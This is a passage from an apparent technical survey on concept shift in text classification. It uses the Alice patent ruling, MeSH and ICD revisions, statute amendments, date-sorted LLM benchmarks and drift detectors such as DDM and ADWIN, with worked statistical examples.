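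Researchers call such an event a natural experiment. Comparing labels before and after the date is not quite enough, because the office may also have hired new staff that month or changed how it assigns work. Documents that the same office handles but the new rule does not cover can serve as a comparison group. Write A₀ and A₁ for the rate of some label among the affected documents before and after the change, and C₀ and C₁ for its rate in the comparison group. Then

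effect of the rule = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

This calculation, called difference in differences, removes any change common to both groups. It is valid only if the two rates would have moved in parallel without the new rule. Researchers can check this for the months before the change, but not for those after it.

### Same application, new answer

The US Supreme Court decided *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* on June 19, 2014. The case concerned Section 101 of the patent statute, which defines the kinds of inventions that are eligible for a patent. An abstract idea is not eligible, however new it is. The Court held that using a third party to reduce the risk of a financial trade was an abstract idea, and that running it on an ordinary computer did not make it eligible. Six days later, the USPTO gave examiners new instructions in *Preliminary Examination Instructions Determining Subject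 Matter* (2014).

The most direct evidence comes from applications that examiners had already approved. Between July 1 and August 15, 2014, the patent office withdrew its approval from 830 applications that had not yet become patents. Gray–Le Coz and Duan (2014), in *Apply It to the USPTO*, analysed the list, which their organisation had obtained through a freedom of information request. The applications were nearly four years old on average, and 82% were in the class for business methods. One covered software that plans meals using seasonal recipes the user likes. After *Alice*, the examiner called this an abstract idea for organising human activity.

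According to the Washington Examiner's *Extent of rejections, pulled allowances following Alice unknown*, the withdrawn applications went back to their original examiners. The rule therefore changed while the text and the examiner stayed the same, which is about as close to pure concept shift as an archive is likely to get.

The 830 cases cannot show how common the change was, because the office had picked out applications that *Alice* was likely to affect and could not say how many it had reviewed. Some of the 830 may also have become patents later, after further argument.

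### The patent office's own study

In *Adjusting to Alice* (2020), Toole and Pairolero, economists at the patent office, measured how often the label changed. Their outcome is whether the first office action, the examiner's first written decision, included an eligibility rejection. The applicant has had little contact with the examiner by then. The affected group contains 33 technology classes whose patents had been challenged in court as abstract ideas, and covers a third of the applications. The comparison group contains 382 other classes. Both groups include only applications filed before *Alice*.

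| First actions with an eligibility rejection | Before *Alice* | After *Alice* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 affected classes | 21.11% | 28.34% | +7.23 points |
| 382 other classes | 5.42% | 6.18% | +0.76 points |

The difference in differences is 6.47 points. After adjusting for technology, month, examiner and the number and length of the claims, Toole and Pairolero estimate the effect at 4.66 points, with a standard error of 0.15.

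Several other results support reading this as a change in the rule. In the affected group, a measure of how abstract the wording was barely changed. In the 17 months before the decision, the gap between the groups differed significantly from its May 2014 level only in September and October 2013, and then only slightly. Rejections on other grounds, such as lack of novelty, obviousness or unclear drafting, did not jump after the decision. Sudden growth in prior art or a general turn towards strictness should have raised those too.

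The effect also depended on how abstract the application's wording was. Based on the published coefficients, *Alice* raised the chance of an eligibility rejection by about 4.7 percentage points for an affected application of average abstractness, 6.4 points for one a standard deviation more abstract, and 3.0 points for one a standard deviation less abstract. Because the rule affected abstract wording more, a balanced test set should reveal it more easily than it would reveal a uniform tightening.

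The adjustment for examiners is weaker than it looks, because the public data used for the *Alice* analysis list only the last examiner on each application, who is often not the one who wrote the first action. The affected group is also very broad. It includes classes for elevators and drilling, where many applications had nothing to do with software, so the estimated effect is probably too small.

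None of the 33 classes covers semiconductor devices, one of the two fields where Suzgun and colleagues' acceptance classifier declined fastest. So *Alice* is unlikely to be the main cause of that decline.

### Checking the headline figures

The key findings of the study by Toole and Pairolero include four percentages for the affected classes:

| Event | Eligibility rejections | Variation between examiners | Period |
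|---|---|---|---|
| *Alice*, June 2014 | +31% | +26% | 18 months |
| Revised guidance, January 2019 | −25% | −44% | 12 months |

All four are relative changes, not percentage points. The 31% is the change from May 2014 to December 2015, minus the change in the other classes, divided by the affected group's rate in May 2014. The averages in the earlier table give almost the same result, since 6.47 is 30.6% of 21.11. The adjusted effect of 4.66 points is 22% of that starting rate, so 31% is at the high end of what the study supports. The 31% also measures first-action rejections, many of which applicants overcome, so it doesn't directly measure how many applications the office eventually refused.

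The key findings place the 25% fall in the year after the guidance, but the technical supplement puts it "between Dec. 2019 and Jan. 2020", a single month. Toole and Pairolero probably meant December 2018. Their regression also shows a large effect, an average fall of 11.6 points, although the 2019 data did not allow them to adjust for the wording or length of the claims. An earlier memorandum, from April 2018, had lowered the rate by only 1.6 points.

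They measured variation as the variance, within each technology and half-year, of examiners' shares of first actions with an eligibility rejection. The supplement gives a rise of "roughly 61%" after *Alice*, which looks inconsistent with the 26%. That figure is the estimated increase divided by the standard deviation of the variance, so it should read 0.61 standard deviations. The increase is about 30% of the average variance before *Alice*.

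Part of that rise would probably have happened even if examiners had agreed as much as before. When nearly all examiners reject very few applications, their rates cannot differ much. For an average rate m, the largest possible variance is m(1−m), which grows by 22% when m rises from 21.1% to 28.3%. The actual variance in the affected classes grew by 35% before any adjustment, so *Alice* seems to have increased disagreement, but by less than the raw figure suggests.

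Disagreement between examiners limits how accurate any text classifier can be. If half of the examiners would reject an application and half would not, no classifier that sees only the text can be right more than half the time on applications like it. Retraining on new decisions can adjust a classifier to the new average standard, but the classifier still can't predict which examiner will get the case.

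USPTO concludes that the 2018 memorandum and the 2019 guidance together largely reversed the effects of *Alice*. The drop in variation was mostly due to the 2019 guidance. Variation began to fall after the 2018 memorandum, but it fell in the other classes too, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

### The date of examination

An examiner applies the rule in force on the day of the decision, even if a different rule applied when the applicant filed. USPTO's *2019 Revised Patent Subject Matter Eligibility Guidance* (2019) explicitly covers applications filed before, on or after January 7, 2019. Sorting an archive by filing year therefore mixes decisions made under the old and new rules, which blurs the change. In this invented example, examiners reject 10% of applications before a ruling in 2014 and 30% after it.

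| Filing year | Examined before the ruling | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 90% | 12% |
| 2012 | 60% | 18% |
| 2013 | 20% | 26% |
| 2015 | 0% | 30% |

The standard changed in a single day, but the last column looks like four years of gradual drift. Similarly, a classifier trained on applications filed in 2011–2013 learns from decisions made both before and after *Alice*, and the filing date alone does not show which are which. Sorting by the date of each office action would show the abrupt change, but that date, like the issue date, is useful only for diagnosis, not for forecasting.

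Claims that were eligible under earlier guidance remain eligible under the 2019 guidance, so the guidance should change labels only from ineligible to eligible, and its effects should not cancel out.

### When applicants adapt

Applicants stop writing claims that examiners reject. After *Alice*, a patent attorney would have had good reason to describe a specific technical improvement instead of a business method on a general-purpose computer. The texts then begin to change while the new rule stays the same, so covariate shift follows the initial concept shift.

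Suppose examiners reject 20% of applications, and a new rule raises this to 40% for claims in the old style but leaves it at 20% for claims in a new style that describes a technical improvement. If three quarters of applicants switch to the new style, the overall rejection rate is 25%. Anyone who saw only the totals would think the rule had little effect, or that examiners had relaxed it again. A classifier retrained on the backlog just after the change would learn how the new rule treats old-style claims, but would have few examples of new-style ones.

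This is why Toole and Pairolero left out applications filed after each event. But as examiners work through the backlog, fewer of the older applications remain, and by December 2015 they accounted for only about 45% of first-action rejections. With fewer applications per examiner, rejection rates also vary more by chance. When Toole and Pairolero stopped the analysis at the end of 2015, the estimated effect on variation fell by about a third but was still significant.

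### Eligibility practice in 2025 and 2026

The *Alice* test still applies, but the office has continued to adjust how examiners use it. In August 2025, it sent an eligibility memorandum to three technology centers that handle many patent applications involving AI. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Memorandum Reminding Examiners Regarding Subject Matter Eligibility Evaluation* (2025) notes that the memorandum expressly announced no new practice. On December 5, the office took a larger step, announcing that it would add *Ex parte Desjardins*, a decision of its own appeals panel, to the examiners' manual (USPTO, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* explains that examiners must now look for concrete benefits in the claims, such as more efficient model training, instead of issuing broad abstract-idea rejections.

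The courts may not follow *Desjardins*. In April 2025, the federal appeals court for patent cases ruled in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that applying established machine-learning methods to new data is not enough for patent eligibility. IPWatchdog's *101 Crossroads* (2025) points out that *Desjardins* could be inconsistent with that ruling.

By May 2026, the USPTO's list of guidance also included an April memorandum on eligibility declarations, which are statements of evidence that applicants can submit separately from the application. A declaration may change the outcome without changing the text that a classifier reads. December 5, 2025 would be a good date for a new study of machine-learning applications filed earlier, but the study would have to separate the effect of *Desjardins* from those of the August reminder and a December 4 memorandum on declarations.

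### Subject headings revised every year

A category scheme can change even when people apply it as carefully as before. The US National Library of Medicine indexes biomedical articles with Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a list that had about 27,000 terms in 2014. Human indexers assign about 13 headings per article on average. The library revises the list once a year and announced 456 new headings for 2008.

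Each kind of revision affects old labels differently. When the library merges two headings, a program can convert the old labels automatically. When it splits a heading, someone has to reread the articles to decide which of the new headings fits. A new heading is the most awkward case because older articles on the topic don't have it unless the library goes back to add it, so a classifier trained on them learns not to assign the heading to such texts.

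Papanikolaou, Tsoumakas and colleagues (2017) tested how much the age of training data matters in *Large-Scale Online Semantic Indexing of Biomedical Articles*. They trained classifiers on 500,000 articles and tested them on the next 1,000,000, divided by date into 20 equal blocks from 2007 to 2013. Scores dropped significantly as the time since the training data increased.

In a second experiment, they fixed the test set at 50,000 articles from July 2013 to January 2014 and extended the training data further and further back. Micro-F pools the decisions on all headings before calculating F1, so common headings dominate it. Macro-F averages the F1 of every heading, so rare headings count as much as common ones.

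| Training data start in | Articles | Micro-F | Macro-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 100,000 | 55.9 | 36.2 |
| August 2010 | 500,000 | 59.4 | 51.3 |
| August 2007 | 1,000,000 | 59.9 | 54.8 |
| July 2004 | 1,500,000 | 60.0 | 56.4 |
| August 2001 | 2,000,000 | 59.6 | 56.5 |
| December 1946 | 4,300,000 | 58.6 | 56.0 |

Doubling the training set from one to two million articles did not improve micro-F, and adding the remaining 2.3 million lowered it by a point. More examples from an unchanged distribution would normally help or make no difference. Rare headings benefited from older articles for longer, presumably because examples of them are scarce.

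Papanikolaou and colleagues call this concept drift, but they list a wider range of possible causes, including the yearly revisions, changes in what the headings mean, scientific fashions and changes in which journals the library covers. They reduced the effect of journal coverage by using only journals that also appear in the test data, but the other causes remain mixed together. In another database, for example, biochemistry fell from 14% of indexed papers in 1991 to 4% about twenty years later, which is a change in label frequencies.

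They could have used the revision dates for a sharper test. Each of their 20 blocks covers three to four months, which is short enough to show whether scores drop suddenly when a new edition of MeSH takes effect. Headings that the library left unchanged in that edition could serve as the comparison group, much as the 382 unaffected classes did for *Alice*.

### Recoding diagnoses

On October 1, 2015, US hospitals and doctors switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and the number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,000 to about 70,000. As with patents, the date of the event decides which scheme applies, and for a hospital stay that is the discharge date.

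If a classifier still produced the old codes, the error would be obvious. Errors are harder to notice when researchers group the codes into broad diagnoses to get a continuous series. The ninth revision counted a heart attack as acute for eight weeks, and the tenth for four. A record that describes a patient six weeks after an attack therefore belongs to "acute heart attack" before the change but not after it, although the broad category keeps the same name.

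Death certificates offer better evidence because statisticians coded the same ones twice. The United States adopted the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases for causes of death in 1999. To measure the effect of the change, the National Center for Health Statistics took certificates from 1996, on which doctors had written the causes in words, and coded them under both the ninth and tenth revisions. Under the tenth revision, influenza and pneumonia accounted for about 30% fewer deaths and Alzheimer's disease for about 55% more. The texts were identical, so the whole difference came from the new categories and the rules for choosing among several causes on one certificate.

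Double coding needs no comparison group and no assumption about parallel trends. It also produces a set of old texts with new labels, which is what a developer needs to repair a classifier. But it is expensive, and an institution has to plan it while people who know the old scheme are still available.

### Questions whose answer depends on the date

A change in a statute works in the same way, except that the old rule often remains correct for old events. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used a language model to help write 312 questions about German law, each with an answer that depends on which version of the statute applies. Legal experts checked the questions. For example, a tenant objects to a termination notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because an amendment that took effect on January 1 removed the need for a handwritten signature.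 Two months earlier, the same email would not have been valid.

For 115 of the questions, the amendment took effect after the training cutoffs of both models tested. The table shows the share of answers that an automatic grader marked fully correct. A legal expert who scored 192 of the study's answers largely agreed with the grader.

| | ChatGPT-5.1, outcome | ChatGPT-5.1, version of the law | Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, version of the law |
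|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| With web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| With statutes filtered by date | 83% | 73–75% | 83–87% | 70–71% |

The last row covers two methods that extract the date of the events from the question and give the model only provisions in force on that day. These older models could apply the new rules once they had the text. Without the text, ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer, and in most cases both models confidently applied the superseded rule. Their scores of 40% and 24% for the outcome overstate their ability, since many questions have only two possible answers and neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any question.

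Like the change of reviewers in the earlier example, this counts as concept shift only if X leaves out the relevant field, here the date. The date was in the question, but the models had not learned the rule for that date, so the remedy was to supply the rule without retraining them.

The study would be stronger with a matched control, in which the same models answer the same questions with the events dated before the amendment. On their own, the models cited the correct provisions in full in at most 3.5% of cases, so some of their errors may come from weak knowledge of German law rather than outdated knowledge.

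Prior and colleagues also tested the reverse, asking about events that fell under an older version of the law. In March 2017, for example, a police officer needed a judge's order for a driver's blood test if a judge was available, but officers have not needed one since August 2017. Three newer models, working alone, gave the correct outcome for 35–50% of such questions about a single provision. Evidence that they favour recent law was mixed. They did significantly better on recent events than on older ones only when they had web search, perhaps because searches mostly return current statutes.

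Models can also keep applying an old rule long after the new one has entered their training data. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on Indian contract law. They correctly answered 80–100% of questions on two areas of settled doctrine, but only 50–70% of those on a 2018 amendment and related case law (five, six and seven out of ten). One explanation is that decades of earlier judgments outweigh a few years of newer ones. But ten questions is a small sample, and those questions may have been harder.

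*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem more systematically, with test cases for 31 kinds of statutory change. All five court-judgment prediction systems tested had significant difficulty responding to revised law, and how well a system adapted depended heavily on its design.

### Mixed and undated changes

A new rule usually comes with other changes. The Supreme Court had already set out the *Alice* test in a 2012 case, but *Sixteen Years of §101*, an analysis of several million patent rejections, finds that practice did not really shift until 2014, when the head of the patent office pushed examiners to adopt it immediately. Toole and Pairolero therefore measured the combined effect of the ruling, the instructions and the pressure to follow them. A researcher who had used the 2012 decision as the date of the change might have concluded that the rule made no difference.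 The switch to new diagnosis codes likewise came with new software and training for coders, who may have changed their habits in ways that the new categories did not require.

Most concept shift has no specific date. The word "awful" stopped meaning "majestic" without any announcement, and examiners can become stricter over ten years without a memorandum. These cases have no backlog of texts from before the change and no obvious group that escaped it. Dated cases cannot stand in for them, because institutions tend to announce changes they expect to matter. The 31% rise after *Alice* is good evidence that a labelling standard can move quickly, but it cannot be used to estimate how far standards drift in an ordinary year.

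## Large language models scored on test sets sorted by date

Most of the classifiers described so far learned their task from labelled examples of one period. A developer can now skip that training and give a general-purpose language model the text to classify, such as a patent, with a list of categories and a written instruction. Such a model has no old training labels to go out of date. But it learned language and what the categories mean from text that ends at some date, and the people who decide the correct labels can still change the standard.

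Prior and colleagues observed instructed models giving outdated answers about amended statutes. They also describe an earlier test by Vladika and colleagues, which used medical questions whose accepted answer changes with new evidence. Eight language models performed much worse on questions that required the current answer. Because the test selected questions with changing answers, it cannot show how common the problem is, which would require testing on ordinary documents sorted by date.

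### How web text changed

In October 2026, Thomas, Block and Goldblum published *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, which covers both the text that models learn from and their scores on dated tests. To study the text, they examined three large collections of web pages that developers use for pretraining. All three come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and together they cover 2013 to 2025.

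Documents grew longer and easier to compress over the years. Their mix of topics, mix of parts of speech, and average embedding moved further from those of 2013 almost every year. The shift within a single collection eventually became about as large as the distance between two of the collections in 2013.

Some of this comes from changes in crawling and from AI-generated text, not from how people write. In 2017, Common Crawl began to visit many more sites, and the number of sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the estimated share of AI-generated text rose sharply. None of these measures uses labels, so they describe only changes in P(X).

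### Models pretrained on a single year

To find out whether the change matters to a model, Thomas and colleagues pretrained a separate small model, with 411 million parameters, on each year of each collection. Every model saw the same amount of text, about 8.2 billion tokens. Its loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. If L(s, t) is the loss on year t of a model trained on year s, then

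excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training and test years. It was also larger when models were tested on text from after their training year than on text from before it, as one would expect, since a page from 2023 can mention the events of 2013 but not vice versa.

The quality of the training text could also explain the difference, because it affects excess loss as well as the adaptation gain. Suppose the mismatch between two years adds 0.10 to the loss in either direction, but training on the later year's pages lowers the loss by 0.02 because they are better training material. The excess loss would then be 0.12 forward in time and 0.08 backward. The wider crawl after 2017 could have had this effect.

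### Nineteen models on twelve dated datasets

In the second part, which is closer to ordinary use, Thomas and colleagues gave written instructions to 13 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They also ran the six Qwen3 models in a mode that reasons before answering, for a total of 19 setups. The 12 datasets include biomedical questions, legal citations, software vulnerabilities and patents. The models stayed fixed, and only the date of the test items varied.

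They then treated each model's scores as a time series and tried to predict the next one. Reporting one score for a whole test set, as is usual, amounts to predicting the average of all past scores. The table compares that average with repeating the latest score and with Chronos-2, a general forecasting model. Errors are in points on a 100-point scale.

| Forecast | Average error, next year | Average error, next month |
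|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The middle row also shows how much scores changed from year to year, because the error from repeating last year's score is the size of the change since then. Scores moved up or down by an average of 2.0 points a year. Some of that movement is chance, because the smaller datasets have only a few hundred items a year. The error kept growing as the repeated score's age rose from one year to eight.

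Recent scores also helped to choose between models. Picking the model with the best score in the latest year identified the next year's best model more often than picking the one with the best long-run average. It also roughly halved the share of picks that scored more than two points below the best model.

A model's latest monthly score forecast its later scores better than its long-run average did, but was a worse guide to choosing between models. To explain this, Thomas and colleagues took each forecast error and subtracted the average error of all 19 models for the same dataset and month. This reduced the latest score's advantage from 19.8% to 3.3%. Most of the advantage had therefore come from changes shared by all the models, which cannot affect their ranking. A run of harder test items would cause such changes, as would a change in labelling that affected every model equally.

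### Patents, preprints and medical headings

Three of the datasets continue tasks discussed earlier. For patents, the model has to name each patent's subclasses in the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), a scheme related to the IPC.

| | Patent subclasses | arXiv categories | MeSH headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2006–2024 | 2007–2022 | 2010–2025 |
| Documents | 190,000 | 2,057,952 | 160,000 |
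| Text given to the model | Title and abstract | Title | Title and abstract |
| Date | Grant | Latest update | Publication |
| Labels | Current CPC codes | Wild-Time's original categories | Headings in the 2026 release |
| Score | F1 | Accuracy | F1 |

The forecast errors above are pooled across all 12 datasets, so the average change of 2.0 points a year cannot be attributed specifically to patents or MeSH.

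On arXiv, Llama-3.1-70B had the best average over past years for each of the 11 years that Thomas and colleagues tried to forecast, but Qwen3-32B, in its reasoning mode, was the best model in 10 of those years. The long-run average kept ranking Llama first because it included so many early years in which Llama had done better. This was the study's most severe case of the long-run average picking the wrong model.

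A change in the mix of categories could reverse the order of the models, whereas an equal increase in difficulty for every model could not. Suppose one model gets 60% of physics titles and 40% of computer science titles right, and another gets 50% and 55%. If 70% of the papers are in physics and the rest are in computer science, the first model leads by 54% to 51.5%. If the proportions are swapped, the second leads by 53.5% to 46%, even though no title's correct category has changed. Separate scores for each category would show whether this happened on arXiv.

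The arXiv dates are also imprecise. A paper first posted in 2009 and revised in 2021 is dated 2021, which makes any trend harder to see.

### Old patents with new codes

The patent task labels each patent with its current codes, whatever the patent's age. The CPC came into use only in 2013, so the labels on patents granted before then cannot be the original ones. Patent offices revise old codes because examiners searching for prior art need one consistent scheme.

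The revisions can be extensive. Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, studied the older American scheme that the CPC replaced. By the time of the study, 40% of the patents granted in 1976 had moved to a different main class. Patents on computers and electronics often moved to another broad field, while those on drugs seldom did. The CPC may be more stable, but today's codes probably differ most from the original ones in the fields where technology changes fastest.

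This invented example shows how relabelling can affect a test of concept shift. An office moves 30% of the documents in a field to a new code. A model that learned the version of the scheme used for the test labels classifies 90% of the documents correctly. A model that learned the other version gets all the moved documents wrong and 90% of the rest right, so its accuracy is 63%.

| Scheme the model learned | Original codes, old patents | Original codes, new patents | Current codes, old patents | Current codes, new patents |
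|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| New | 63% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Both models' scores change when the scheme does if the test documents have their original codes, but stay flat if they have current codes. With current codes, the model that learned the old scheme still makes the same mistakes on the moved documents. Because it makes them equally often in every year, sorting the scores by date doesn't show them.

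Current codes therefore suit a study of patent acceptance, but they are a poor choice for a study that uses the code as the label and tests whether the categories have changed. If scores on the patent task rise or fall with the grant date, the more likely causes are new wording, a new mix of fields or uneven coverage in the training text.

MeSH is less clear-cut because old articles may lack newer headings. A model that assigns a new heading to an article from 2010 could be right by current standards but be marked wrong. Its scores on old articles would then be too low, and it would seem to improve on later ones.

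The original patent labels still exist, since PatentsView's *Data Download Dictionary for Granted Patent Data* lists the current CPC codes and the IPC codes at the time of grant in separate files. Scoring models on the IPC codes at grant would keep any change in the categories visible.

### Scores that rise and scores that fall

Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026, on two of the datasets. Both versions did worse on later items in one dataset and better on later items in the other.

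The scores fell on SCIDOCA, which consists of paragraphs from scientific papers published between 2012 and 2025. Each paragraph has its citations blanked out, and the model has to match each gap to a paper from a list. The list contains all the papers cited in the article, so the task becomes harder if later articles cite more papers, even if the writing is the same. The model may also have memorized some of the older articles.

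GPT-5.6 scored higher on questions about later articles in StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020 that the model has to answer from memory. All of these articles were old by the time OpenAI trained GPT-5.6. One plausible reason is that the web contains more about the news of 2020 than the news of 2007.

Neither trend looks like concept shift. The paper an author cited doesn't change over time, and neither does the answer to a question about a past event. So an upward or downward trend in a fixed model's scores is weak evidence that the correct labels have changed.

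### Could the models have memorised the answers?

A language model's pretraining data may include test items and their answers. That would raise its scores on older items, and the drop on newer ones would look like ageing. Many researchers check for this by comparing scores on items from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends.

The result of this check depends on how the questions are written. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) made two kinds of question from the same pool of arXiv papers in mathematics and physics. A language model wrote 1,643 problems based on theorems in the papers. On these, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher for papers dated after their cutoffs than for earlier ones. The other questions were sentences from the abstracts with words left out. On these, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower for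 papers dated after their cutoffs, and three other models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on a similar set of papers.

They conclude that memory of a document helps mainly when the question repeats its wording. The two kinds of question also test different abilities, so the result may have another explanation. If their conclusion is right, document classification is fairly exposed to this effect, because the model receives an exact title or abstract, and many web pages print these next to the subject codes.

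A drop in scores after the cutoff does not prove memorisation. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) scored five leading models on forecasting questions that had no answer until at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. The models could not have memorised these answers, but four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. A model has more information about the world near its cutoff, and that information gradually goes out of date.

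Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone cannot separate the two effects. Let m be a model's average error on questions from before its cutoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let m₀ be the error it would have made without memorised answers. Memorisation has lowered the error by m₀ − m. Nobody observes m₀, and every value from m to 1 fits the data. If m is 0.15, the reduction could be anything from 0 to 0.85, and more questions would not narrow the range.

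Researchers can use extra information to distinguish memorisation from legitimate knowledge. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually around a model's training cutoff, while memorised answers stop there, so a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff points to memorisation. A second model with an earlier cutoff can also serve as a comparison group, as in the studies of *Alice*. Zhang and Stadie applied such methods to leading models and found one sign of memorisation at the cutoff. Five other models had looked suspicious in the simple before-and-after comparison, but with these methods Zhang and Stadie found no significant memorisation at the cutoffs they tested.

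Scores also change over time on problems that a model cannot have memorised. Thomas and colleagues repeated their monthly forecasts on a set of programming problems, using only those released after each model's cutoff. Forecasts based on the latest score still had a 39% smaller error than forecasts based on the long-run average, compared with 45% when they included older problems.

### Fewer hateful posts and newer words

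*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a classification task with everyday language. It had 20 language models label Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as respectful or toxic and compared their answers with human labels for hate speech. GPT-4o, the best model, had an F1 of 76 on hateful posts from 2017 and 60 on those from 2022, while its F1 on the other posts stayed at 74. The paper attributes such declines to associations that models learned from older text. For example, they associate "gammon" with ham, but the word has since become a political insult.

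Their own results suggest a duller explanation for much of the fall. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts in every year, apparently because it called every post respectful. The F1 of such a model on the non-hateful posts depends only on their share p:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Its values of 67.1 in 2017 and 82.8 in 2022 imply that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the sample to about 29%. If GPT-4o had kept its 2017 error rates for each class, this label shift alone would have lowered its F1 on hateful posts from 76 to about 63 and raised its F1 on the other posts from 74 to about 78. The rise did not happen, so GPT-4o probably got somewhat worse at the task, but by much less than 16 points.

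In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues isolated the effect of new vocabulary using 341 pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The second sentence in each pair replaces an established term with a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling". The meaning is the same, so the label should be too. GPT-4o changed its answer on 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so on more than 10%. This is almost purely covariate shift, though an equally rare old word might have had a similar effect.

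### Changing user prompts

The studies above vary the date of the test items. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) also varies the date of the training data. Its framework, LENS, uses 479,000 English prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, along with the models' answers. Seegmiller and Preum sorted the prompts by time and divided them into 12 equal parts, which they call months.

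The main measure of change is MAUVE, which turns each prompt into an embedding, groups similar embeddings and compares how often each group occurs in two samples. A value near 1 means the samples are alike, and one near 0 means they have little in common. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other, while training prompts scored 0.54 on average against prompts from a later month. Later prompts tended to be longer and to give more detailed instructions about format.

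To measure the effect, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one model in each pair on 10,000 prompts and answers dated up to some month, and the other on 10,000 dated up to and including the later test month. Both models then answered the same 100 prompts from the test month, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. Seegmiller and Preum ran similar comparisons across user groups and regions, training the second model on data from the same group or region as the test prompts.

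| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | First model lost | First model won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper's headline figure, an average loss rate of 73%, is the mean of these three rows. The loss over time is much smaller. Excluding ties, the model with newer data won about 54% of the comparisons, and its lead tended to grow with the gap in time. The design probably understates the value of recent data, because the newer model's training set also went back to the first month and so overlapped with the older model's.

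The two models in each pair had the same base model, amount of training data and test prompts, so the better answers on later prompts came from the later training data. A developer who tested the older model only on prompts from its own training months would not have noticed that it did worse on later ones. This is a good reason to keep dates in test sets and score the latest items separately.

The cause of the loss is less certain. Seegmiller and Preum describe the change as covariate shift, but how much the prompts changed does not predict the loss very well. Prompts differed more over time than between user groups, as measured by MAUVE, but the loss over time was half as large. The later training data also contained later answers, which came from a changing set of OpenAI models, and GPT-4o may have preferred the style or quality of those answers. If a single model wrote new answers to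 all the prompts before training, any remaining gap would have to come from the prompts.

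## Tests of methods for detecting concept shift

The studies described so far used finished archives. Someone who runs a classifier has to notice a problem while documents are still arriving, often before anyone knows their correct labels. A drift detector compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. Some detectors track the classifier's errors, which requires the correct labels of recent documents, while others need only the texts or the classifier's predictions.

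### Monitoring the error rate

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced a simple error monitor, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). After each document, DDM compares the classifier's answer with the correct label and updates the error rate p over all i documents so far. It also calculates the standard error of that rate:

s = √(p(1−p)/i)

DDM stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest, called p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min.

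In this invented example, the classifier gets 20% of the first 1,000 documents wrong. A new rule then raises its error rate to 30%, and the errors are evenly spaced. The lowest values are p_min = 20% and s_min = 1.26%, so the warning level is 22.5% and the drift level is 23.8%.

| Documents so far | Errors so far | p | s | p + s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% | 1.26% | 21.3% | |
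| 1,100 | 230 | 20.9% | 1.23% | 22.1% | |
| 1,200 | 260 | 21.7% | 1.19% | 22.9% | Warning |
| 1,300 | 290 | 22.3% | 1.15% | 23.5% | Warning |
| 1,400 | 320 | 22.9% | 1.12% | 24.0% | Drift |

The detector reaches the warning threshold exactly 153 documents after the change and the alarm threshold after 363. If the classifier had first handled 5,000 documents at the old error rate, the alarm would have taken about 650 documents, because p averages over the whole history and the earlier correct classifications slow its rise.

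ADWIN (adaptive windowing) avoids this dilution. *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* explains that ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and compares the older and newer parts at every cut that leaves both reasonably large. If the two parts differ enough, it reports drift and drops the oldest results until the difference is gone. In the example, one comparison would be between 20% and 30%, however long the earlier history was.

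Testing so many cuts also makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) ranked ADWIN first for finding true changes but found it prone to false alarms. DDM raised fewer false alarms but responded more slowly. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, recommend DDM for sudden changes and EDDM, a variant that tracks the distance between successive errors, for gradual ones. EDDM is more sensitive to noise.

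### What labels can and cannot establish

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on artificial data in which the correct answer for every case reversed at a known moment, the easiest kind of change for an error monitor to detect. In one test, a decision tree ended with an error rate of 49% without DDM and 8% with DDM, which triggered retraining. DDM also raised no alarm on census data from a single point in time, where the concept should have been stable.

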